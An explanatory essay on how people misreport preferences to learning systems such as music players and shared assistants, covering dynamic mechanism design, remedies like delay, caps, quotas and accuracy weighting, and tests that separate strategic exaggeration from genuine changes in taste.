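Suppose the designer picks the style with the higher reported value and charges nobody. Ben can get Y by claiming it is worth $4 a round to him. Ana can answer by claiming $5, and both soon report the highest number allowed.

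Now suppose each person pays for the loss their presence causes the other. Without Ana, Ben would have had Y for two rounds, worth $4 to him. Ana gets X, which is worth $6 to her, and pays $4, so she gains $2. She can't reduce her payment by claiming less, because it depends only on Ben's report. If Ben exaggerates enough to get Y, he has to pay $6, the value Ana loses, for something worth $4 to him. Both do best by telling the truth, as in a second-price auction.

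### When Ben learns more later

Suppose instead that Ben's work may change. Y is still worth $2 to him in round one, but in round two it is equally likely to be worth $7 or $1, and he learns which when round two begins. The assistant can also use a neutral style in round one, worth $1 to each of them. Choosing X or Y in round one fixes that style for both rounds, while choosing the neutral style leaves the choice between X and Y open for round two.

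| First choice | Total value in round one | Average total value in round two | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $3 | $3 | $6 |
| Y | $2 | $4 | $6 |
| Neutral | $2 | $5 | $7 |

The neutral style is best because the assistant can then switch to Y if Ben's value turns out to be $7 or to X if it is $1. In round one, Ana pays the $1 Ben loses, since he would have had Y without her, and Ben pays the $2 Ana loses, since she would have had X without him. In round two, Ben gets Y and pays $3 if he reports $7. If he reports $1, Ana gets X and pays $1. On average, each of them gains $1 over the two rounds, after payments.

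If the designer instead collected all of Ben's average bill of $3.50 in round one, Y would be free to him in round two. Ben would then report $7 even if Y was worth only $1 to him, and Ana would lose a style worth $3. So if the decision depends on a later report, the payment has to depend on that report too.

The first payment also gives Ben a reason to report his prospects truthfully. Suppose only he knows the probability that Y will be worth $7. The neutral style is the best first choice if this probability is above 1/4. Ben loses $1 on it in round one and gains $4 in round two if the $7 comes up, so he wants it only under the same condition. If the probability is really 1/10 and he gets the neutral style by claiming 1/2, he loses 60 cents on average.

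### The dynamic pivot mechanism

Bergemann and Välimäki (2010), in *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism*, extend this way of charging to any number of people and rounds. In each round, the designer makes the decision that maximises everyone's expected total value, and also works out what the best decision would have been without each person. With discount factor *d*, each person's bill is

(others' value now, under the decision made without her − others' value now, under the actual decision)

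+ d × (others' best future value after the decision made without her − others' best future value after the actual decision).

The designer calculates both future values as if she took no further part. In the first example, with d = 1, Ana's $4 is the $2 Ben loses in round one plus the $2 he loses in round two. In the second example, the future part is zero in round one because the neutral style leaves every option open.

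With these bills, a person's payoff over all rounds equals the total value with her in the group minus the total value without her. Her reports can't change the value without her, so she wants the value with her to be as large as possible. The designer can maximise that value only if she reports honestly.

Nobody does better by leaving, and no bill is negative, so the designer never needs outside money. The bills can be much smaller than in a one-off auction. Suppose an assistant completes one task per round, three people have tasks worth $10, $6 and $2 to them, and d = 0.9. The person with the $10 task goes first and pays 78 cents, which is the value the other two lose by waiting an extra round. In an auction for a single slot, she would pay $6.

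Truthful reporting is best here whatever the other people's preferences are, but only if they report truthfully too. Suppose Y has a 40% chance of being worth $7, and Ben reports this chance honestly but always claims $7 in round two. If Ana is honest, she never gets X, and she pays $1 for the neutral style, which is worth $1 to her, so she gains nothing. If she exaggerates enough in round one to fix X at once, she pays $5.40 for something worth $6 and gains $0.60.

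The result also assumes that:

- each person's value depends only on the decision and her own preference;
- people's preferences develop independently of one another, apart from the effects of the shared decisions;
- an extra dollar is worth the same to a person however much she has already paid;
- everyone knows the probabilities with which preferences change, including how decisions affect them.

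### Keeping the money in the group

Under the dynamic pivot mechanism, the designer keeps the payments. If Ben received Ana's $4 in the first example, he could raise it to $5.80 by claiming that Y was worth $2.90 a round to him.

Athey and Segal (2013), in *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism*, construct payments that keep all the money among the participants. The basic idea is that each person receives or pays the amount by which her new report raises or lowers what the others can expect to gain.

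In round two of the second example, Y is equally likely to be worth $7 or $1 to Ben. Before he reports, Ana expects $1.50, because she has an even chance of getting X, which is worth $3 to her. If he reports $7, she gets nothing, so he pays her $1.50. If he reports $1, she gets X, so she pays him $1.50. The difference between the two payments is $3, which is what Ana loses when Ben gets Y, so he has an incentive to report truthfully.

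Ana can't profit by exaggerating either. If she claimed that X was worth $6, one of them would pay the other $3 instead of $1.50, but she would still receive nothing on average. This is why the payment has to depend on the *change* in her prospects. However, this works only if the odds are right. If the probability that Y will be worth $7 is really 80% and Ana knows it, she would receive an average of 90 cents if she is honest and $1.80 if she claims that X is worth $6.

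The guarantee is therefore weaker than the dynamic pivot mechanism's. Truthful reporting is best on average, given correct beliefs about other people, but not necessarily for every combination of preferences they might have. Bergemann and Välimäki also point out in their survey that some people may prefer not to take part.

### How long a first preference matters

How much a first report should affect later rounds depends on how long the preference behind it lasts. Pavan, Segal and Toikka (2014), in *Dynamic Mechanism Design*, measure this persistence with an *impulse response*, the amount a later preference would change if today's preference were one unit higher and all later chance events stayed the same.

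For example, suppose a listener's value for an hour of jazz is φ times its value in the previous round plus a random shock. The impulse response after *k* rounds is φᵏ. After five rounds, it is about 0.03 with φ = 0.5 and 0.59 with φ = 0.9. With φ = 1, it stays at 1. A high impulse response doesn't mean that the first preference predicts later ones well. Even with φ = 1, large shocks make the listener's later tastes hard to predict.

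The impulse response determines how much better off someone with a higher initial value must be. She could always copy the reports of someone whose value is slightly lower, and she would then enjoy everything that person gets a little more, for as long as the difference in their tastes lasts. To keep her honest, the designer has to leave her with at least this advantage. If she receives xₜ hours of jazz in round *t*, an extra unit of initial value must therefore raise her expected total payoff by the average of

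x₀ + dφx₁ + d²φ²x₂ + …

With one hour in every round and d = 0.9, this comes to 1.8 if φ = 0.5 and 10 if φ = 1. Payments don't appear in the formula, so the decision rule alone determines how payoffs differ between people with different initial values. Two truthful payment schemes with the same decision rule can therefore differ in a person's expected total payment only by an amount that doesn't depend on her preferences. The designer can change when people pay or give them a fixed rebate, but any other change in expected payments means changing the decisions or giving up truthfulness. The result requires that preferences vary along a continuous scale and that payoffs and later preferences change smoothly with them.

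Pavan and colleagues also identify the decision rules under which payments can make truthful reporting best, if the next preference depends on earlier ones only through the current one. In the jazz example, payments can do this if a higher report never lowers the expected total of hours, weighted as in the formula above. The service may then respond to a higher report by playing less jazz at first, as long as it makes up for the loss later. With d = 0.9 and φ = 0.5, an hour lost now counts as 1 and an hour gained next round counts as 0.45, so making up for one lost hour next round takes at least about 2.2 extra hours.

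If a person's preference next round depends only on her current preference and on past decisions, she does best to report truthfully even if she lied last round.

A provider that wants to maximise revenue, instead of its users' total value, will deliberately underserve people who report low values, so that people with high values have less reason to imitate them. Suppose initial values for a service are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the usual solution, the provider subtracts φᵗ times (1 − the initial value) from a customer's value in round *t*, and serves her only if the result is positive. Someone who starts at 0.4 gets nothing in the first round, because 0.4 − 0.6 is negative. If φ = 0.5 and her value is 0.4 again two rounds later, the provider subtracts only 0.15 and serves her. If φ = 1, it still subtracts 0.6 and turns her away. The amount subtracted can even grow over time if what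 she privately knows at the start is the direction in which her tastes are moving.

### When the designer can change the rules

Suppose Ana and Ben choose a style in each of two rounds, with their original values of $3 for X and $2 for Y. Ana pays $2 a round for X and gains $2 in total. Now suppose the provider can use her first report to set a new price for round two. If she reports $3, it charges her $2.99 in round two, and her total gain falls to $1.01. If she reports $2.10, she still gets X for $2 in round one, and the provider then charges her $2.09. Her total gain is $1.91, so she does better by understating her preference.

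This is the *ratchet effect*, which the Soviet factories also faced with their targets. People hide information because the designer will use it against them. The provider may lose as well. If customers who value X at $3 and at $2.10 both report $2.10, the provider can't tell them apart, and it has no better information for setting its new price than it had for the old one.

Bergemann and Välimäki show that a designer who maximises everyone's total value needs to commit only to the current round's payments. The designer will still want to carry out the original plan in later rounds, so people have nothing to fear from an honest report. But a designer who maximises revenue has a reason to depart from the plan once people have revealed their values. Bergemann and Välimäki also cite Marco Battaglini's finding that this problem is less severe when preferences change over time. An old report is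 then a poorer guide to what someone will pay now.

Even a well-designed payment rule would not make users of a music service or chatbot rate honestly unless the company convinced them that it would not use this year's ratings to set next year's prices.

### How well the theory fits preference learning

A personal learner needs no payments if it really tries to serve its user. The user's reports impose no loss on anyone else, so the dynamic pivot mechanism always charges her zero. Charging the horror fan wouldn't help either. She hid her clicks because the film service had no accurate model of her tastes.

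The dynamic pivot mechanism also fails if the designer has the wrong model of how preferences change. Suppose the designer believes that Y has an even chance of being worth $7 to Ben in round two, while Ben knows the chance is 1/10 and has no way to report it. If he honestly reports that the neutral style is worth $1 to him, the designer chooses it and he loses 60 cents on average. If he claims the neutral style annoys him, the designer chooses X, which corrects the designer's mistake, and he loses nothing. Recommenders and language models have to estimate how people's tastes develop, often from reports that may be strategic, so such errors seem likely.

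Shared systems also use one person's reports to predict what another will like, which conflicts with the assumption of independent preferences. Bergemann and Välimäki's survey gives an example that we can apply to a shared assistant. A single session can go to Ana today or to Ben tomorrow. Ben will value it at 1 or 0, and the chance that he values it at 1 is one-third if Ana's value is below 0.5 and two-thirds otherwise. The session should go to Ana if she values it at 0.4, but to Ben if she values it at 0.6, because his expected value is then higher than hers. No price today can achieve this, because it would have to be at most 0.4 for Ana to accept when her value is 0.4 and at least 0.6 for her to refuse when her value is 0.6.

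The designer can solve this by billing Ana tomorrow for Ben's actual value. Her expected bill is then 0.33 in the first case and 0.67 in the second, so she wants the session only when she should have it. But she must still be using the service tomorrow to pay, and people can leave an online service at any time.

Truthful reporting is harder to achieve when someone's enjoyment depends on facts that only another person knows. How much Ana enjoys a restaurant depends on how good the food is, and Ben may be the only one who has eaten there. *Dynamic Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Nath, Zoeter and colleagues, 2015) cites proofs that, in general, no mechanism that decides and charges at the same time can be both efficient and truthful in such cases. The paper therefore separates the two steps. People first report what they know, and the designer makes the decision. They then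 report how well it turned out for them, and the designer sets the payments.

The main example Nath and colleagues give is a hospital that outsources medical scans to experts. The hospital knows how difficult a scan is, each expert knows his own skill, and the result depends on both. In an earlier two-step mechanism, people had nothing to gain or lose by lying in the second report. Nath and colleagues make telling the truth strictly better than lying, but only for problems in which the designer chooses a group of people and each member's result depends on what the members know. A service that asked Ana to rate the restaurant after her meal would already be collecting the second report, but it would still have to base payments on it.

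Money causes difficulties of its own. The theory treats Ana's $3 as more important than Ben's $2, even if Ben is poorer and needs his style more. Much less is known about the best rules when people are averse to risk or can't afford large payments, and Bergemann and Välimäki describe these cases as considerably harder to analyse. The designer also has to work out what the system would have done without each person. For two people and three styles this takes a few lines of arithmetic, but for a language model it could mean estimating how the model would have behaved without each annotator's labels. (Some remedies avoid money altogether.)

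The system may also change what people want. The dynamic pivot mechanism allows for this if the designer knows how preferences will change, but it values each round by the preferences people have in that round. Suppose a round of Y would make Ana value Y at $4 in round two. Choosing Y for both rounds is then worth $8 in total, $4 to Ben and $4 to Ana, which is more than the $6 that X would give her. The designer chooses Y, and Ana pays nothing.

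If Ana judges by her future taste, she gains $4 by being honest but only $2 by paying for X. But if she judges both rounds by her present taste, Y is worth nothing to her, and she does better by claiming that X is worth $5 a round. She then gets X, pays $4 and gains $2. Payments make honesty best for her only if she agrees with the designer about which of her preferences should count, and that is partly a moral question.

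## What can be done without payments?

Few services could charge a listener for pressing thumbs-down, but designers can still change when a report takes effect, how much it counts and for how long. They can also limit how many strong claims each person can make, or give more weight to people whose reports prove accurate. All of these remedies make the system learn less well in some respect.

### Using reports later

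Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, study learners that wait. In a learner with a delay of D rounds, each action depends only on reports that are at least D rounds old. Suppose each round is worth between 0 and 1 to the person reporting, and her discount factor is *d*. Today's report can't affect her until D rounds from now, and everything from then on is worth at most

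d^D + d^(D+1) + d^(D+2) + … = d^D/(1 − d).

With d = 0.9 and a delay of 44 rounds, this comes to 0.097. All the later influence of her report is worth less than a tenth of the most she could gain in a single round, so she won't give up more than that today to get it.

With this delay, the buyer who turned down bargains to bring the price down refuses a price of 0.5 only if the item is worth less than about 0.6 to her, and accepts it only if it is worth more than about 0.4. The seller still can't assume her answers are truthful, but he knows how wrong they can be. Haghtalab and colleagues design learning methods that tolerate errors of this size.

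The delay means that the seller acts on old information. The simplest way to build it in is to run 44 copies of a learning algorithm in turn, with each copy handling every 44th round. Each copy then learns from only 1/44 of the data, and total regret can be up to 44 times as high. Updating in batches is often more efficient, but a service that updates every Sunday gives people a reason to misreport on Saturday. Haghtalab and colleagues solve this by using one copy in odd weeks and another in even weeks, so a report always waits at least a full week, and regret at most doubles. With a more careful design for their pricing problem, delay only adds a term proportional to 1/(1 − d) to the regret, ignoring logarithmic factors.

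*Learning to Lead* (Wu, Zhong and Yang, 2025) applies delay to a harder problem. In each round, the person has a new private type, such as a mood, and the system asks her to report it. She may lie, and the system sees neither her payoffs nor what she does afterwards. It also doesn't know at first how its choices affect its own payoffs. Delay makes her nearly myopic, so her reports become informative about what she wants. The system narrows down her preferences by repeatedly dividing the possibilities and using her reports to decide which part to keep. Its regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds.

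Both results require people to discount the future. At d = 0.5, a delay of 5 rounds is enough to keep the value of influencing later rounds below a tenth of the largest possible gain in one round. At d = 0.99, the delay must be 688 rounds. If a user doesn't discount, a delay removes only the influence of her last few reports, and it protects the system fully only if it lasts as long as she uses the service. Haghtalab and colleagues suggest that discounting may partly reflect people's doubts about whether they will still be taking part later. If so, the services that people expect to use for years need the longest delays, and they can't respond to a change in someone's tastes until the delay has passed.

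Delay also limits only the present loss people will accept to misreport, and a small loss may still allow a large distortion. If a listener's present loss is the square of her distortion on a scale from 0 to 1, a loss of 0.1 allows a distortion of 0.32. If misreporting causes no present loss, as with most feedback buttons, even a tiny later benefit makes it worthwhile. Delay is therefore better suited to purchases and listening time than to thumbs ratings.

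### Letting each person matter less

Limiting one person's influence discourages misreporting however patient she is. *Differential privacy* is a standard that computer scientists developed to protect people whose data enter a calculation. It requires that changing one person's data never changes the probability of any result by more than a chosen factor. Haghtalab and colleagues note that researchers have also used it in mechanism design.

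Suppose the factor is 1.1 and covers everything the system does in response to a person's reports. If her payoffs are never negative, no misreport can raise her expected total by more than 10%. Someone who expects 50 points over the next hundred rounds could still gain up to 5, far more than the tenth of a point that delay allowed. Honesty is therefore only approximately best, and people who act together can gain more. For ten of them, the factor is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6.

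Systems meet the standard by adding random noise. If a thousand people choose a number from 0 to 10 and a heater uses the mean, one person can move it by at most 0.01. Noise with a standard deviation of about 0.15 then keeps the factor at 1.1. With ten people, the standard deviation would have to be about 15, more than the dial's whole range. The simplest method needs a hundred times as much noise to keep the same factor over a hundred daily settings with fresh noise each day. The standard doesn't suit a personal learner, because a music player that does nearly the same thing whatever its only listener reports isn't learning from her.

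A *cap* sets a direct limit. Suppose a hundred people each rate a song once and an enthusiast rates it fifty times. She has a third of the weight in the average, but if the service counts each person once, she has about 1%. She still has a reason to give the song 10 when she thinks it deserves 7, so a cap limits the damage without making her honest. She can also get around it by opening more accounts. (An incognito mode is a cap of zero on what someone does in one category.)

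A cap on the strength of reported preferences can block some manipulations entirely. The annotator who got the bullet-point answer by claiming to value bullet points at 10 would have failed if the method had capped weights at 1, because the answer would have appeared to be worth 1.1 instead of 9.95. But if someone really cared ten times as much as everyone else, the same cap would discard most of the strength of her preference.

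Using the median makes exaggeration useless in a single round, and it can do so over many rounds if the system always uses reports in the same way. Chloe gained by exaggerating on Monday because the controller set Tuesday's temperature to the mean of the stored reports. Suppose it had instead used the median of all stored reports every day, choosing one of the two middle numbers when the count was even. As long as Chloe kept wanting 7 and the others didn't react to her reports, reporting 7 would give her a temperature on every later day at least as good as any other report would.

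Using the median stops encouraging honest reports if a person's preference changes. Suppose she wants 7 today but expects to want 4 by spring. An honest report today will still be in the record then and will pull the median up, so she has a reason to understate now. A median also ignores how strongly people feel and how much they know.

### Forgetting

A system can also reduce the influence of early reports by gradually forgetting them. A fixed learning rate removes the extra weight that a running mean gives early reports, but it gives the latest reports more weight. Over a hundred rounds, switching from a running mean to a fixed rate of 0.3 reduces the total influence of each of the first 37 reports and increases that of every later report.

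The temptation to misreport shifts accordingly, and in a shared system, people may compete to report last.

Forgetting also makes estimates less accurate. Suppose a person's preference stays the same and each report equals it plus independent noise. With learning rate α, the variance of the estimate eventually settles at

α/(2 − α)

times the variance of one report. At α = 0.3, this is 0.18, so the estimate is about as accurate as an average of six reports, however many she has sent. At α = 0.05 it is as accurate as an average of 39, but an early misreport then takes about 14 rounds to lose half its weight, compared with two rounds at 0.3.

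Forgetting alone may not bring back an option that the system has stopped offering. Suppose the greedy music player lets folk's score drift back from 0 to a neutral 0.5, while jazz has a score of 0.8 because the listener finishes 80% of the jazz it plays. The player won't play folk again until jazz's score falls below 0.5, which takes two skips in a row at a learning rate of 0.3. It takes longer at a lower rate, so a designer who wants to undo early mistakes should also make the player retry old options.

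### A limited number of strong claims

People exaggerate partly because they can claim to feel strongly about everything. The mechanism in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) prevents this by requiring each person's reports across many decisions to match the known frequency of each preference.

Suppose Ana and Ben share a music player for a morning and an evening session. Ana wants jazz both times, which is worth 1 to her in the morning and 2 in the evening. Ben wants folk both times, which is worth 2 to him in the morning and 1 in the evening. The player chooses the music with the higher reported value and tosses a coin if they tie. If there is no limit on claims, both always report 2, so the coin decides both sessions and each of them gets a total of 1.5 on average.

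Now suppose each of them must report 2 for one session and 1 for the other. Ana reports 2 for the evening and Ben reports 2 for the morning, so each gets the session they value more, which is worth 2 to them. If Ana reports 2 for the morning instead, both sessions end in ties and she gets 1.5.

Jackson and Sonnenschein's general version links many such decisions. Suppose a person can prefer either of two options, strongly or mildly, and these four preferences are equally common. Each person then has to report each preference on a quarter of the decisions. The mechanism treats the reports as true and applies the rule the designer wanted to use.

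With the totals fixed, a person can only lie by moving reports from one decision to another, which doesn't change the overall mix of reports that other people face. If moving them made her better off, the designer could have built the same rearrangement into the original rule and helped her without hurting anyone. Jackson and Sonnenschein assume that the rule is already efficient, meaning that no alternative makes one person better off on average without making another worse off, so no such improvement exists. They prove that as the number of linked decisions grows, the results approach those the rule would produce with honest reports. Groups that coordinate their lies also gain less and less as the number grows.

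With few decisions, a quota can force people to lie. A listener might have to ask for jazz, folk and metal once each over three evenings when she wants jazz on the first two and folk on the third. She could make only one false report by asking for jazz, metal and folk, in that order. But if she can't stand metal when she wants jazz and doesn't mind it when she wants folk, she'll ask for jazz, folk and metal instead, which makes two reports false. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) "Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions"* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) uses a case like this to correct the original theorem, under which people would tell as few lies as the quota allowed. With *m* kinds of preference, they may tell up to *m* − 1 times as many. The share of lies still shrinks to zero as the number of decisions grows.

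In *Quota Mechanisms*, Ball and Kattwinkel (2023) calculate how large the remaining errors can be. If a doctor has a quota for each of three drugs and treats 200 patients, on average at most 10% get the wrong drug. If the quota for one drug is a percentage point below the actual need and there are many patients, fewer than 2% get the wrong drug. They also prove that no other mechanism without payments can give a better general guarantee for a given mismatch between a person's quota and their actual needs.

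A large, lasting change in preferences causes much larger errors. If a listener wanted jazz 30% of the time when the service set her quota and now wants it 60% of the time, at least 30% of her reports must be false. Slowly changing moods are also a problem, even if the long-run frequency stays the same. If a mood lasts twenty rounds on average, a hundred rounds contain only about five moods, and their mix may be far from the quota. Ball and Kattwinkel describe later designs that handle persistent preferences by rejecting sequences of reports that an honest person would be unlikely to send. These designs require precise knowledge of how preferences change.

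A service that is still learning what someone likes doesn't know what quota to set for her. If it estimates the quota from her first month of reports, she again has a reason to distort those reports to get a quota that suits her. A fixed allowance, such as ten "super likes" a month, requires no estimate. It still makes her choose what matters most to her, but it can't show whether she cares more this month than last.

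### Weight for accurate reports

Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, reward people with influence instead of money. A navigation platform asks its workers which of two statements is better, for instance one that a road is congested and one that it is clear. Each worker reports a probability. The platform takes a weighted average of the reports, uses it as a label to train a language model, and later checks road sensors to find out which statement was true. It then updates each worker's weight:

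new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error).

The formula matters because other ways of rewarding accuracy can encourage lies. In one of Hao and Duan's examples, a platform gives a worker a weight of 1 if her report is within 0.2 of the truth (1 for congestion, 0 for none), 0.5 if it is off by more than 0.2 but no more than 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A worker who thinks congestion is 60% likely expects a weight of 0.3 if she honestly reports 60%, but 0.6 if she reports 80%.

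With squared error, a worker who believes the probability is q and reports r has an expected error of

(r − q)² + q(1 − q).

She can't change the second term, and the first term is smallest when she reports what she believes. If q = 0.6, her expected error is 0.24 when she reports 0.6 and 0.28 when she reports 0.8. Each round's result multiplies her weight, so honest reporting also maximises her expected weight in later rounds.

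Exponential weights, a no-regret method, can give people a reason to misreport even if it uses squared error. At a learning rate of 1, a worker who believes that congestion is 80% likely does best to report about 90%.

Hao and Duan compare the platform's total squared error with that of the single most accurate worker. With N workers and T rounds, they prove that the difference is at most

3√(T ln N / 2)

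if the platform sets α to (2/3)√(2 ln N / T). With ten workers, the average excess error per round is at most 0.32 after 100 rounds and 0.03 after 10,000. A median can't match this. If one worker is always right and two always report 50%, the median is always 50%, and its excess error stays at 0.25 per round.

A more accurate newcomer can eventually overtake a worker with an established reputation. Suppose there are ten workers and 10,000 rounds, and a newcomer starts with a tenth of an established worker's weight but has an expected squared error 0.1 lower in every round. By Hao and Duan's bound, the newcomer's expected weight overtakes the established worker's within about 1,600 rounds. Occasional sensor errors create only a small incentive to misreport. With a 5% error rate, a worker who believes an event is 90% likely does best to report 86%.

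Hao and Duan also trained small versions of GPT-2, an old language model, to recognise busy radio channels. Their method did better than the alternatives they tried. But the reports came from recorded signal measurements, so the test can't show how people would respond.

The proof assumes that workers want as much weight as possible and don't care what the platform does with their reports. A worker who lives on a quiet street, however, may want drivers to think it is congested. The platform uses a small α so that it can learn accurately over a long period. With ten workers and 10,000 rounds, α is 0.014, so a completely false report reduces her weight by only 1.4%. She can build up influence by reporting honestly for months and then use it on the one question she cares about.

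A worker might also care about her share of the total weight, which determines her influence on the average. The proof covers only her own expected weight, and Hao and Duan say that results for more complicated aims would be hard to obtain.

The method is hard to apply to preference learning mainly because it needs a fact to check reports against. Sensors can show whether a road was congested, but not whether a listener likes a song. If the platform treats the majority's opinion as the truth, people's reports gain weight when they agree with the majority. Hao and Duan find this fault in a common method that estimates the right answers and the workers' reliability together from the same reports. If the platform instead checks a rating against the listener's later behaviour, she can change her behaviour to match the rating. So the method suits feedback about whether an answer is correct much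 better than feedback about whether someone prefers its tone.

| Remedy | What it assumes | What it prevents or limits | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | People discount the future and lose something now by misreporting | Giving up much now to influence later rounds | Slow response to new information |
| Differential privacy | Many people share the system and few of them coordinate | One person's gain, however patient she is | Noise, which is overwhelming in small groups |
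| Cap on weight | Nobody can open extra accounts | The damage one person can do | Strong preferences count for less |
| Median | Preferences are single-peaked and stable, and the system uses no other rule on the reports | Gains from exaggeration | The system ignores strength of feeling and expertise |
| Forgetting | Old reports lose their relevance | Lasting influence of early reports | Noisier estimates and more temptation to distort late reports |
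| Quota | Many independent decisions and known, stable frequencies | Claiming to feel strongly about everything | Forced false reports when the quota doesn't fit |
| Weight for accuracy | The system can check a fact, and people want only weight | Exaggerating to gain weight | Useless for pure preferences, and single lies stay cheap |

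## How can misreporting be told apart from a real change of preference?

A listener rates how much she likes jazz every month, and her first five ratings are 8, 8, 8, 5 and 5 out of 10. Her taste may have fallen from 8 to 5. It may also have been 5 all along, if she exaggerated until the music player had learned to play plenty of jazz. If the player's learning rate falls over time, she has a reason to exaggerate early, because her later ratings have little influence.

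If the player uses her ratings to choose music for other people too, the reason for those ratings also matters to them. If it assumes her ratings are accurate, it may infer that fans tire of jazz after three months and play less of it to people who still love it.

### Why the ratings can't settle it

We can write each report as the sum of three parts:

rₜ = θₜ + bₜ + eₜ

Here θₜ is her preference, bₜ is the *strategic bias*, meaning whatever she adds or subtracts to influence the learner, and eₜ is error. Leaving out error, these are three of the many histories that fit her ratings:

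| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her rating | 8 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Her taste, if it fell | 8 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Her taste, if she exaggerated | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Her taste, if both happened | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the last row, her liking for jazz starts at only 3, but she wants to hear more of it than an honest rating would bring. She exaggerates, so the player plays a lot of jazz, and she comes to like it more even as her ratings fall. Her misreporting caused a real change in her preference.

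Any other series of tastes would fit too, as long as the bias made up the difference. Ratings from thousands of similar listeners would average out the errors but would still reveal only the sum of taste and bias. Econometricians say the two parts are not *identified*, meaning that more data of the same kind can't separate them.

To separate a user's present taste from the bias in her report, researchers need an assumption about how one of them behaves. The most useful assumption is that her bias depends on the report's later effects, while her present taste does not. If researchers can change those effects and keep everything else the same, any change in what she reports must come from the bias.

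### Six tests

| Test | If she is exaggerating | If her taste changed | If she has no settled preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell a random half of listeners that the learner will ignore this rating | Their ratings are lower than the other half's | Both halves give similar ratings | Both halves scatter widely |
| Announce a longer horizon or a greater weight on ratings | She exaggerates more | Her rating stays the same | Her ratings scatter as before |
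| Announce which round is the last | Her rating drops in that round | Nothing special happens in that round | Nothing special happens in that round |
| Ask again through a channel the learner can't use | The second answer is lower while she is exaggerating | The two answers agree at each date | The answers differ in no consistent direction |
| Compare with costly behaviour elsewhere | Her ratings fall but her behaviour stays the same | Both fall | Her ratings tell us little about her behaviour |
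| End the incentive and wait | The shift disappears | The shift remains | Her ratings keep scattering |

The first test works only if listeners know that the learner will ignore their ratings. If a service discards ratings secretly, people have the same reason to exaggerate as before, so the comparison doesn't measure bias. It can still show how much the songs people got by exaggerating changed their tastes.

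The second test can check the size of a distortion as well as its direction. Ana, who shared her heater with a colleague from the second round on, did best when she overstated by 0.8 if they shared it for one round and by about 1.7 if they shared it for three. A change of taste would be unlikely to produce that pattern. The music-player experiment used a test of this kind, but it had no separate measure of what people enjoyed.

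A drop in exaggeration in the last round is easy to miss. Under a running mean, each new report has less influence than the one before, so there may be hardly any exaggeration left by the last round. If rating a song takes no effort, the user also loses nothing by exaggerating once more out of habit.

Habit also weakens the last test. In the ultimatum-game experiments, some people who had trained an AI kept rejecting unfair offers after the training ended. A lasting shift may therefore be a habit of misreporting. In the mixed case, it may be a real preference that began as a misreport.

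Costly behaviour, such as buying concert tickets, is harder to fake than a rating. But comparisons between groups can mislead if different people join or leave them. Hubner (2026), in *It's complicated*, tests whether single people and people in couples have the same preferences, using what households buy instead of what anyone says. The two groups could differ because certain kinds of people are more likely to find partners, even if nobody's preferences change. Hubner therefore tests whether there are enough single people with each kind of preference to match the people in couples, and rejects that hypothesis in Dutch, Russian and Spanish data. A music service should take the same care, since its average jazz rating can fall from 8 to 5 just because jazz fans have left.

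### One test with numbers

Suppose a service runs the first test on 400 listeners in month two. It tells 200 of them, chosen at random, that it will discard their ratings for that month. In month five it repeats the test with 400 other listeners.

| | Average when ratings count | Average when the service discards them | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month two | 8.0 | 6.2 | 1.8 |
| Month five | 5.1 | 5.0 | 0.1 |

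If people answer honestly when their ratings don't count, the average taste fell from 6.2 to 5.0. This accounts for 1.2 points of the 2.9-point fall in ordinary ratings, and the other 1.7 points come from a decline in exaggeration. If ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of the 1.7-point figure is about 0.28, so chance is unlikely to explain the decline in exaggeration.

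This conclusion could still be wrong. Suppose half of the people who are told that the service will discard their rating don't believe it and exaggerate as before. The gap is then only half of the bias. The true bias is 3.6 in month two and 0.2 in month five, so the average taste rose slightly, from 4.4 to 4.9. Treating the gap as the whole bias would wrongly show a fall of 1.2.

A gap can also appear when nobody exaggerates. If everyone's true rating is 8, but a third of the people whose ratings don't count enter 5 without thinking, their group averages 7 while the other group averages 8. The service would then wrongly attribute the one-point gap to exaggeration by the other group.

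Misreporting can be widespread even when the gap between the averages is zero. If half of the listeners add 2 to their ratings and half subtract 2, the average doesn't change, but the standard deviation rises from 2 to 2.8 if the bias is unrelated to taste. The service should therefore compare the spread of the ratings as well as the averages.

The test also measures only what people want now. It can't show whether the fall of 1.2 happened because earlier exaggeration had filled their feeds with jazz. The service would have to randomly vary how much jazz people heard to find that out.

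All tests of this kind depend on people understanding their incentives. *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (2026) assigned parents preferences over schools, so the researchers could count every misreport. One of the systems tested tries to give families schools that are high on their lists. Under that system, a parent can improve her chances of keeping her first choice by moving a popular school she doesn't really want into second or third place. Parents did this at low rates, and not meaningfully more often than under the other systems. If people don't notice that a misreport would help them, their failure to respond to the incentive isn't evidence that they answer honestly.

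### Working back from school rankings

When researchers can't run an experiment, they can model how people choose what to report and use the model to infer their preferences from their reports. Economists have developed this approach mainly for school admissions. According to *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025), laboratory experiments and real admissions data consistently show that people behave strategically when a system rewards it, which often disadvantages families who know less about how the system works.

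In *Demand Analysis Using Strategic Reports* (2018), Agarwal and Somaini studied how families ranked elementary schools in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some popular schools rarely had places left for students who ranked them second, so a family that ranked one popular school first and didn't get in could lose its chance at another. Students had priority at the two schools closest to home. Agarwal and Somaini found that rankings changed abruptly at the boundaries where this priority changed, although families on either side presumably had similar tastes. They found no sign that the priority affected house prices or the number of families living on each side.

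One can treat a family's ranking of schools as a choice between lotteries. Suppose school A is worth 1 to a family, school B is worth 0.7 and school C is worth 0. If the family ranks A first, it has a 40% chance of getting A and otherwise ends up with C, because B is already full. If it ranks B first, it is sure to get B. Ranking A first is worth 0.4 on average and ranking B first is worth 0.7, so the family ranks B first even though it prefers A. An observer can conclude from this ranking only that B is worth more than 40% of what A is worth to the family.

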